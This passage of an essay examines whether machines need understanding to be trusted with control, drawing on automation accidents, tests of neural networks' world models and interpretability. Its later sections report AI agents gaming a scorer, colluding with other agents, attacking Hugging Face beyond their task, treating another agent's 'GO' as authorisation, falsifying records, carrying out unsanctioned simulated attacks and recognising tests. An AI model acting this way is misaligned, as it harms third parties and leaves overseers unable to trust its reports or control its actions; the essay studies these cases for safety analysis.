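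Taking over is also difficult. Manual skill fades without practice, and the operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over after an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare. She also saw that the first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience.

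She added that if engineers use a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. For example, Princeton fusion researchers have tested PACMAN, a framework that links several learned models of a plasma, in five experiments on a working machine. It completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, and one of its developers told SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* that a focused human operator takes seconds to respond. People set PACMAN's goals, which they can do in advance.

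Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training. Suppose an autopilot hands control to the pilot without warning once every 10,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year will face this about once every 12 years, too rarely to learn from it. If the autopilot becomes ten times as reliable, most pilots will never face it, and most who do will be handling it for the first time.

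### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at night while the captain was resting.

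The readings were wrong for about a minute at most. In that time the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but he mostly kept the nose up. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

A machine that had learned only that raising the nose makes an aircraft climb would also have held the nose up. But the pilots had been trained, and pilots learn early that the way out of a stall is to lower the nose. They had the causal model but did not apply it, probably because they never recognised that they were in a stall. The instruments made the stall harder to recognise. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning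 stopped when the stall was at its deepest and came back when the pilot lowered the nose. Less than a minute before the impact, the pilot told the others that he had been holding the nose up for some time. The captain, who had returned to the cockpit, immediately told him not to climb.

The BEA found that the co-pilots also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable speed readings there. Better training would have helped, but it would not have given them more time or a clearer picture of what the aircraft was doing.

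The autopilot had detected that it could no longer rely on its information and had alerted the crew, as supporters of machine understanding often ask machines to do. Such an alert is useful only if the person receiving it is ready. Holding a fixed nose angle and engine power until the airspeed readings returned would probably have saved the aircraft. The crew had a written procedure for this, and a fairly simple controller could have followed it too. As with MCAS, giving the machine a causal model was one possible remedy, but a simpler one was available.

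Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating people who work with opaque AI systems like dog handlers. A handler can't explain how a dog detects explosives, but by training with it she learns what it can do and when to doubt it. Similar knowledge of a machine, though not of the process it controls, could help an operator notice early that something is wrong. But acquiring this knowledge takes a lot of shared practice, and reliable automation gives operators very little practice with its failures.

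### What assessors need to grasp

Assessors have more time, because they judge a machine's safety case before the machine enters service. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the machine is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In UK nuclear regulation, one purpose of a safety case is to show that the people responsible understand the risks. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that safety cases are losing this purpose. AI tools can help produce long, consistent documents quickly, and reviewers who read a fluent text may wrongly think they understand the subject. Psychologists describe a related error, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

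The problem extends beyond safety cases. Bloomfield reports that in January 2025 four US government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, described a "software understanding gap". They said that investment in producing software had outstripped investment in understanding it for decades, and that organisations could not verify that the software they depend on was safe or secure.

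Bloomfield uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding to say what reviewers should grasp. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin describes understanding as a grasp of a connected body of commitments that is grounded in fact and that a person can use to reason and act. The commitments support one another, so someone who has memorised the facts without connecting them doesn't understand the topic. The commitments don't all have to be true. Elgin calls a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it helps people see what matters by leaving other things out. For instance, Xing and colleagues model the plasma as a rigid body without mass. Real plasma deforms and has mass, but the model captures how a small vertical drift grows.

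Whether a falsehood is felicitous depends on what people use it for. The assumption that a pilot responds within a few seconds may be true enough for one obvious fault in a quiet cockpit, but Boeing applied it to a fault that sets off several alarms.

Elgin also requires that an account be tied to the world by examples that have the features they stand for. Boeing's simulator sessions stood for a sensor failure but lacked the alarms that come with one. An assessor who asked what each test was an example of might have noticed that the alarms were missing. Bloomfield adds Hannah Arendt's idea that people first try to fit an unprecedented event into their old categories. He wants reviewers to look for signs that those categories have failed.

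He proposes two documents. An *Understanding Basis* would contain an argument, with evidence, that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision, along with the simplifications the argument relies on and what could overturn it. Each participant would also write a *Personal Understanding Statement* explaining what they themselves understand, so that others can challenge it. Reviewers might have to find the flaw in a plausible automated argument, or defend their judgement without the software's help.

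Bloomfield describes this as work in progress and has not yet tested it in trials. A language model could write both documents, so the live questioning seems more valuable than either. But the proposal does make a vague demand for human understanding specific enough that a particular person can fail to meet it.

### Approval without comprehension

A person who understands nothing can carry out a procedure that only requires them to approve or reject. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives the example of programming agents that ask permission to run a command that the user can't realistically assess in time. Explanations don't necessarily help. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Lumbroso cites, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

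Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. He wants every important decision to be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. An assessor of MCAS might have written that it was acceptable because pilots correct a false activation within a few seconds, but would not be if they took longer with all the alarms sounding. A third party could have run that test, and the 10-second result from 2012 should at least have reopened the decision.

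For AI agents, Lumbroso suggests testing the condition that is supposed to change the decision. In his example, an agent recommends one way of keeping users logged in to an app, and records that it would choose another if a security review required a user's withdrawn access to end at their next request. A second reader predicts from the record that this requirement would change the choice. Someone then gives the same model the original task with the requirement added, a rerun that isn't possible with a human judge. If the model makes the same choice again, the stated reason may not have been the real one, although Lumbroso lists other possible causes, such as missing context or unstable behaviour.

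Judges in Virginia made sentencing decisions without such records. For some nonviolent offenders, they saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison, which they could follow or ignore without giving a reason. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants. A person had decided every case, but the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed the cases together. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show that written reasons would have reduced the difference.

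The security researcher Josiah Dykstra doubts that fuller understanding is a realistic goal. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that people have never fully understood large software systems, and that they should state where their understanding ends, who is responsible for the rest, and how someone could intervene. He adds that relying on software differs from relying on a colleague who knows more, because a colleague can be held to account and will often admit to being unsure, while current AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether or not their answers are well founded.

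### Which processes people can understand on a machine's behalf

Speed is mainly a problem for operators. Designers can spend months thinking about an instability that lasts 3 milliseconds, and the plasma controllers work because their designers did so. Designers have more trouble with open processes, in which conditions arise that they could not describe beforehand. If a process is poorly understood, designers have no sound model to build into the controller, and assessors have none to check the design against.

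People's understanding therefore substitutes best for the machine's when the process is slow, bounded and well explained by theory, such as the water level in a reservoir. If the controller goes wrong, an engineer has hours to notice, consult a colleague and close a valve. A fast process can also qualify if it meets the other two conditions and its safety does not depend on an operator stepping in. MCAS failed this last condition because its safety assessment relied on the crew reacting within seconds.

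A poor theory of a process matters less when the process is slow and its effects are reversible. People could delegate such a process to a machine in small steps and check the result of each, much as doctors adjust a lithium dose gradually and check the effect of each change.

A software agent with broad access to a company's network and the internet has none of these advantages. It can act faster than anyone can follow, it encounters other people's software and sometimes their attacks, and no theory predicts everything its owner would object to. Human understanding isn't enough to justify trusting such an agent. The agent's own understanding of the network might be, but people would still need some way of knowing that it had that understanding.

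It is often better to change the process before delegating it. The owner can have the agent work on a copy of the network, release its changes in batches after review, and keep the backups where the agent cannot access them. People then need to understand only those limits, not everything the agent might do within them. These limits sacrifice much of the speed that made the agent attractive. If nobody can set such limits and a mistake would be serious and permanent, people's understanding of the process is not enough reason to hand it over.

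Refusing can also do harm. Experimenters can decide not to run a plasma, but a company can't postpone an automated attack until its staff are awake. One of Dykstra's examples is a defensive agent that changes firewall rules and user accounts by itself. A company could reasonably forbid it to erase a computer but let it disconnect one overnight, because someone can reconnect it in the morning.

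## Whether a machine's understanding can be tested

An owner who wants to know whether a controller understands a power plant can ask it questions, set it tasks or stage faults. Each of these tests some kind of performance, so people who would trust a controller on its track record can object that requiring understanding adds nothing to requiring a good record. The theorems that infer from a controller's competence that it has a model don't answer this objection, because they also start from performance.

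To answer the objection, someone would have to find two machines with equally good records, show with a test that one has a better model than the other, and show that the difference matters when conditions change. Researchers have come close to this with neural networks small enough to study in detail.

### Success, failure and the Chinese Room

According to Thórisson and Kremelberg, a thousand landings by an autopilot show neither that it understands landing nor that landing requires no understanding. Anyone who draws either conclusion has no reason to ask how the autopilot would perform with a damaged flap.

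In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue against inferring understanding from success. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are so good that they take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A popular reply is that the man, the rules and the room together understand Chinese. Thórisson and Kremelberg mostly side with Searle against this reply, because nothing in the room checks the rules against the world or revises them. But they think a machine that did both could understand.

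The more important question for someone deciding whether to rely on a machine is whether a list of answers could perform as well. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. Thórisson and Kremelberg make a similar argument and conclude that a workable system would need general rules and some way to produce new ones. Good answers to a wide range of unexpected questions are therefore strong evidence that the machine isn't relying on a list, but weaker evidence that it has a causal model, because a general rule can still be wrong about what causes what.

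### Four tests and an adder

Bieger and Thórisson propose testing four abilities. They illustrate them with an adder, an electronic circuit that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their sum in binary. They add delays to the circuit, so signals take time to pass through it.

- *Prediction*: from the values at some points in the circuit, the machine works out values elsewhere or at other times. It may have to reason backwards, from an output to the inputs that could have produced it.
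- *Goal achievement*: the machine has to bring the circuit into a required state.
- *Explanation*: the machine picks out the cause that matters. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If one input was 1 all along and the other has just changed, a good explanation mentions the change.
- *Re-creation*: the machine builds the thing from other parts, such as an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

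Thórisson and colleagues consider prediction the weakest evidence of understanding and re-creation probably the strongest. They rank explanation above goal achievement because a machine can sometimes reach a goal by a trick, without a proper causal model. They want testers to use all four kinds of evidence, since any one alone could mislead.

A version of their goal test with invented delays shows how it works. The machine controls A and B but can only watch C. It has to make X, the last digit of the sum, equal 1 at time 9, and it may never switch on A and B together. A change in A or B takes three steps to reach X, and a change in C takes five. X is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, so

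X(9) = A(6) ⊕ B(6) ⊕ C(4)

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values it joins is 1. The machine should look at C at time 4. If C is 0, it should have A on and B off at time 6. If C is 1, it should have both off.

A machine that had learned only that switching on A tends to switch on X would fail whenever C was 1 at time 4. If C is random, that is half the time, and the machine's chance of passing ten trials is 1 in 1,024. But a machine could pass every trial with a memorised routine of reading C at time 4 and setting A to the opposite at time 6. To expose this, the tester can lengthen C's delay by two steps and tell the machine, so that X depends on C at time 2. A machine that represents the delays will read C earlier, while one with the memorised routine will still read it at time 4 and fail whenever C's value then differs from its value at time 2. No record of the original circuit,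 however long, would include this trial.

Failing a test doesn't always show a lack of understanding. If C's signal took only two steps, X would depend on C at time 7, after the machine had already set A and B. Bieger and Thórisson note that an opponent who controlled C could then make the task impossible, even for a machine that understood the circuit perfectly.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

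Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained neural networks of the type behind language models on directions for trips through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The networks never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from nearly shortest routes, and one from random routes.

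The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, so that it had to find its way from wherever it was. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of replacing each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
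|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

Routes in the shortest-route training data averaged just under 40 turns. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, only about a third of routes that long would contain a replaced turn, and about a third failed. A single replaced turn was therefore probably enough to make most routes fail.

The researchers also tested the networks' grasp of the map without detours. In one test, the networks had to identify continuations that were legal from one situation but not from another. The random-route network identified nearly all of these, and the shortest-route network only 20 per cent. In another test, two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, so the same continuations should have been possible after both. Even the random-route network scored only 50 per cent. When the researchers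 drew the map implied by that network's routes, they found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route network and found that it did have a good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at least nine times in ten. They also edited that activity, replacing the signal for the taxi's actual intersection with the signal for another one next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, which it never did without the edit.

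On long routes, the network tended to lose track of its location. Its signals for different intersections overlap, and when the correct one weakened, another could replace it and produce a turn that was legal at another intersection but not the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. A smaller network with a similarly good map lost track of its location a third as often and reached 96.7 per cent without this strengthening. A newer training method, in which the network also learns to predict its own next internal state, gave the best representation of the streets.

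So Vafa and colleagues seem to have been wrong about the random-route network's map, but probably right about the others. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same method to the networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, respectively, met the nine-in-ten standard. Their finding about the random-route network also supports Thórisson and Kremelberg's view that a machine can fail for reasons unrelated to what it understands. An accurate map is of little use to a passenger if the driver can't use it reliably, but it helps engineers a good deal to know that they need to repair the position signal rather than the map.

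### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing what force produced them. Isaac Newton later identified that force as gravity, which is proportional to the product of two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of their distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a neural network that could predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law.

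Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's, and three left out distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

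The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a network that receives only positions has little evidence about how large the force on a light planet is. That force is proportional to the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit. But the network could have worked out the distances, so the lack of evidence about mass doesn't explain the formulas that omit distance. The taxi dispute suggests another reason for caution, since a network might contain information that it fails to use in a new task.

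Even so, the result shows that accurate prediction can establish little about control. A controller that had to push an asteroid off course would send it along a path that no natural orbit in the training data had followed, so the controller would need to know how forces change motion. The same researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but they seemed to represent only as much of the board as they needed to do so. Those that did better on tests of whether they represented the whole board also adapted better to new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

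### Definitions without use

The owner of a software agent that works in ordinary language can easily test its understanding by asking it to explain something, such as how a firewall works. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give reasons not to trust the answer too far. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get both the definition and the poem wrong, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can use the concept. A correct definition may be poor evidence about machines if they misunderstand in ways that people don't.

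"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But after a correct definition, they misjudged whether an example fitted the concept in more than a quarter of cases, and failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. The paper calls this "potemkin" understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

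These results have limitations. The paper gives the error rate for judging examples as 0.55, but this is double the actual rate, scaled so that guessing scores 1. As evidence that the tasks weren't simply too hard, the researchers gave examples of mistakes that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make, but human scores on the same tasks would have been stronger evidence. The models are also old. In a separate test, each model judged examples it had written. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Later models might therefore do better, though DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others overall at using the concepts it had defined.

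For language models, explanation may be weaker evidence of understanding than goal achievement, which reverses the order that Thórisson and colleagues proposed in 2016. A language model's training text contains many explanations, so the model can produce one without being able to apply it. Bieger and Thórisson partly anticipated this problem. They suggest asking a machine that can explain tennis how it would play in microgravity, which is harder to answer from memorised statements.

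### Looking inside the network

A machine may answer a test question correctly by using a causal model or a shortcut that happens to work. Interpretability researchers try to tell which by studying a network's internal activity. Many train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from that activity. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use properly. In the 2024 taxi experiment, a probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time in the shortest-route network, yet that network still failed when it had to take detours. Researchers get better evidence by changing the internal activity and observing the effect, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

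Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger network. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later, on average across a thousand texts. With these patterns they can list concepts that are active in the model but have not appeared in its output. When the model was given code with a bug, for example, the list showed that it had detected the bug.

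*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a model read a passage in Spanish. Researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. We would expect one edit to change all these answers consistently if they depended on a shared representation, but not if the model had stored each answer separately.

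But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, so something outside the pattern the researchers had edited governed its writing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that blocking these patterns removed the model's more complex reasoning but left ordinary conversation intact. A reactor controller might likewise use one representation to report on the coolant and another to control the valves. Inspectors who found a sound representation behind the reports could not assume that it also controlled the reactor.

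The method is also limited mainly to concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues describe the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. A list of active concepts also doesn't show how the machine represents the causal relations between them. If "pump" and "pressure" both appear, an inspector still doesn't know whether the machine represents the pump as raising the pressure.

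To find out, the inspector would have to test that relation separately. Beckmann and colleagues did so for the streets of Manhattan. They inserted the signal for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct one for 77 per cent of the streets they tested. They could score the result because they had the true map and it never changes. Nobody has a comparable map of a company's computer network and all the people who might attack it.

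Interpretability can also help people check the performance tests. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active in the model while researchers were testing its behaviour. Suppressing these words could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. If a controller detects that a fault is staged, its success may be poor evidence of how it would handle a real one.

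### What tests add to a track record

The results from the taxi networks are a good answer to the objection. On undisturbed trips, the shortest-route and random-route networks both produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time, so that record gave no reason to choose one over the other. On the test of whether they could tell different situations apart, the shortest-route network scored 20 per cent and the random-route network scored 100 per cent. The random-route network was also the one that coped with detours. Evidence about the networks' models therefore supported a prediction about detours that the record of ordinary trips didn't.

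A supporter of track records could reply that the detours and other tests should count as part of the record. This reply is reasonable, and anyone who makes it concedes most of what supporters of understanding need. The objection is right that tests of understanding are tests of performance, but it doesn't account for how people choose the trials. A record of ordinary use contains whatever happened to come up, while a tester can change one thing at a time, including things that rarely or never change in ordinary use.

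Staging a rare disruption can reveal far more about how a car handles it than observing ordinary trips. Suppose the disruption occurs on one trip in 100,000, and a car mishandles it one time in five. A million ordinary trips would include about ten such disruptions and two failures, which an assessor could easily attribute to chance. If a tester stages the disruption 300 times, the car will fail about 60 times. If another car never fails in 300 staged disruptions, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in such disruptions is below 1 per cent.

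This calculation covers only disruptions that someone has thought of and can stage. Bieger and Thórisson acknowledge that designing a good test requires a good understanding of what the machine is supposed to understand. The designer of an adder has that understanding, but nobody has it for everything that might happen to a software agent on the open internet. If a machine has coped with many different kinds of staged change, and inspection shows that one internal model was responsible, there is some reason to expect it to cope with a new kind. That reason is stronger the more closely the new change resembles the old ones, but the 3/p rule can't be used to calculate how strong it is. In the taxi experiment, every forced turn was legal and the streets stayed the same, so a tester would have to close a bridge to learn how the random-route network would handle it.

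## Whether understanding makes a machine safer to trust

If a software agent passes enough tests of understanding, its owner has reason to think it can predict what its actions will do to a network. The owner still needs a separate reason to think the agent will use that knowledge as the owner would want. The argument for requiring understanding doesn't provide one, because all of its premises concern what a machine knows. Understanding can also make misuse easier, just as the accountant who understands a company's books best is the person best placed to steal from it.

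### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this problem when learning machines could do little more than play board games. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. His main example was checkers programs that compared games they had won with games they had lost, then adjusted how much weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

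He worried partly that people may need much longer to understand a machine's strategy than the machine needs to carry it out, so their criticism comes too late. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who fall over because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. An off switch likewise doesn't help people who don't know when to press it.

Wiener also worried that a machine might pursue a purpose people didn't really want. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points and sacrifice the country.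 If people can't intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He doubted that greater intelligence would solve this. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. The analogy is weak, since a slave has interests of his own before anyone buys him. Whether a machine acquires similar interests depends on how people build and train it.

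Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Much later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed but regretted Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

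Samuel's reply doesn't deal with the bottle factory, whose owner went bankrupt even though every bottle followed from his own instruction to maximise production. Samuel had a stronger case when he denied that such a machine wants to ruin anyone, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine wanting anything. Samuel's view has also become less reassuring as machines have learned more. He chose most of the factors his program could consider, and the program mainly adjusted their weights. In a modern neural network, training produces the rules that connect the programmer's intentions to the machine's behaviour, and nobody can read them all.

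### Knowing what people want

An agent that has to cut the cost of running a company's network might fail to understand any of three things:

- *The process*: it shuts down a server because it doesn't represent the payroll system's dependence on that server.
- *The instructions*: the owner tells it to remove old copies, meaning outdated programs, and it removes old backups.
- *The purposes*: it correctly predicts that deleting the backups would save money and leave the company unable to recover from a fire, but it doesn't represent that the owner cares about recovering.

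A causal model of the controlled process covers only the first of these. A reactor controller could have an excellent model of the reactor and no information about why people want electricity. That may not matter if engineers can write down everything they want from the controller, but the owner of a software agent usually can't write down everything they want from the agent.

The agent could also understand all three and still delete the backups because its training rewarded low bills. It could explain, if asked, why the owner would object, but it lacks the disposition to act on the owner's purposes. "Disposition" here means only a regular tendency in behaviour, which is compatible with Samuel's denial that machines have wills. A test that asks for explanations would not reveal the problem.

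Better understanding can make an agent more dangerous, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a weak agent makes a mistake on 20 tasks in 1,000, and each mistake costs £1,000. Its average cost is £20 a task. A stronger agent makes only two such mistakes, but on one task in 1,000 it exceeds its authority and does £50,000 of damage, because it can get into systems that the weak agent couldn't. Its average cost is £2 + £50 = £52 a task. If the owner can limit its access so that overstepping costs only £5,000, the average falls to £7 and the stronger agent is the better choice. Which agent is better therefore depends largely on whether the limits hold against an agent that understands them.

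### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found evidence of this gap between understanding and disposition. According to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), some systems cheated in METR's evaluations although they were aware that users didn't intend this. A much more serious case followed a year later.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string. Under the instructions, agents could use only one specified weakness, and any other route would count as a failure. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them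 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flag for any task, but they had inferred from the paper describing the test that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its scorer made no such check. The agents already had answers that would have passed, so the attack did not raise their scores.

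The agents understood the software well enough to break into a real company's servers, but they were wrong about the scorer. They understood their instructions, which they discussed at length in the reasoning they wrote before acting. METR reports that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents. This resembles Wiener's war game, except that these machines could describe the difference between winning on points and doing what people wanted.

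Some of the agents seem to have misunderstood who could give permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An employee who understood how authority works in a company would not accept permission from a colleague who had no authority to give it. OpenAI had trained agents to work together in other settings, and it believes the unauthorised communication came from that training.

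Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to take part. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them participated. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model, so those that refused had probably learned much the same things about computers as those that joined.

OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The model may have learned from the added instructions what was allowed, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate disposition from understanding. But it suggests that people can greatly change what a machine does with its knowledge without retraining it.

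The agents' motives remain uncertain. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to analyse the transcripts with AI agents that were often unreliable, and written reasoning may not fully reflect what causes an action. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the report, one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to deceive the scorer. Even so, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The ones METR noticed were obvious small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. People who rely on a track record need it to be accurate, and an agent that understands how they keep it may be able to change it.

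### Simulated attacks and a shelved release

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its victims get from someone else. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed such attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity were off, and the attacks affected no real systems.

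The more capable model was not more restrained here, but the figures don't show that Astra was more inclined to attack. If both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, with Sol succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, the results would be much the same as those observed. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on Astra, since a more skilful model does more damage even if it is no more inclined to attack.

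OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, overall, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own alignment tests. Both this and AISI's result can be true, because a model may improve on most tests and get worse on one. In that case, an average over many tests would be a poor guide for a company planning to use Astra for security work.

Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had said in August that it was training its models to stay within their original task and permissions, and that the next generation already incorporated many of its advances in alignment. If GPT-6.1 Astra had that training, it wasn't enough to keep the model reliably within scope.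 A model can leave its scope because it misjudges where the scope ends or because it tends to ignore it, and the reported result doesn't show which was the cause. OpenAI could hold back the release without knowing the cause because it relied on the model's performance in tests, as supporters of track records would recommend.

### Machines that recognise tests

Such tests are useful only if the machine behaves in them as it would in use. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of tests and always behaves well in those, while in real use, and in tests it takes for real use, it fails with probability f. Testers will then observe a failure rate of

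(1 − q) · f

If q is 0.9 and f is 1 per cent, they will see one failure in 1,000 tests and conclude that the machine is ten times as reliable as it is. The 3/p rule changes in the same way, because only the unrecognised tests count. After n tests without a failure, the testers can have 95 per cent confidence only that f is below

3 / (n(1 − q))

For 3,000 tests, this limit is 0.1 per cent if the machine recognises none of them, 1 per cent if it recognises nine in ten, and 10 per cent if it recognises 99 in 100. The testers usually don't know q, so they can't calculate the limit. A machine needs some understanding of its situation to recognise a test, so in this respect a machine that understands more can be harder to trust on its record.

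Needham, Edkins and colleagues, who included the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Across random pairs of one test transcript and one real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test higher 83 per cent of the time. People scored 92 per cent, and guessing would score 50.

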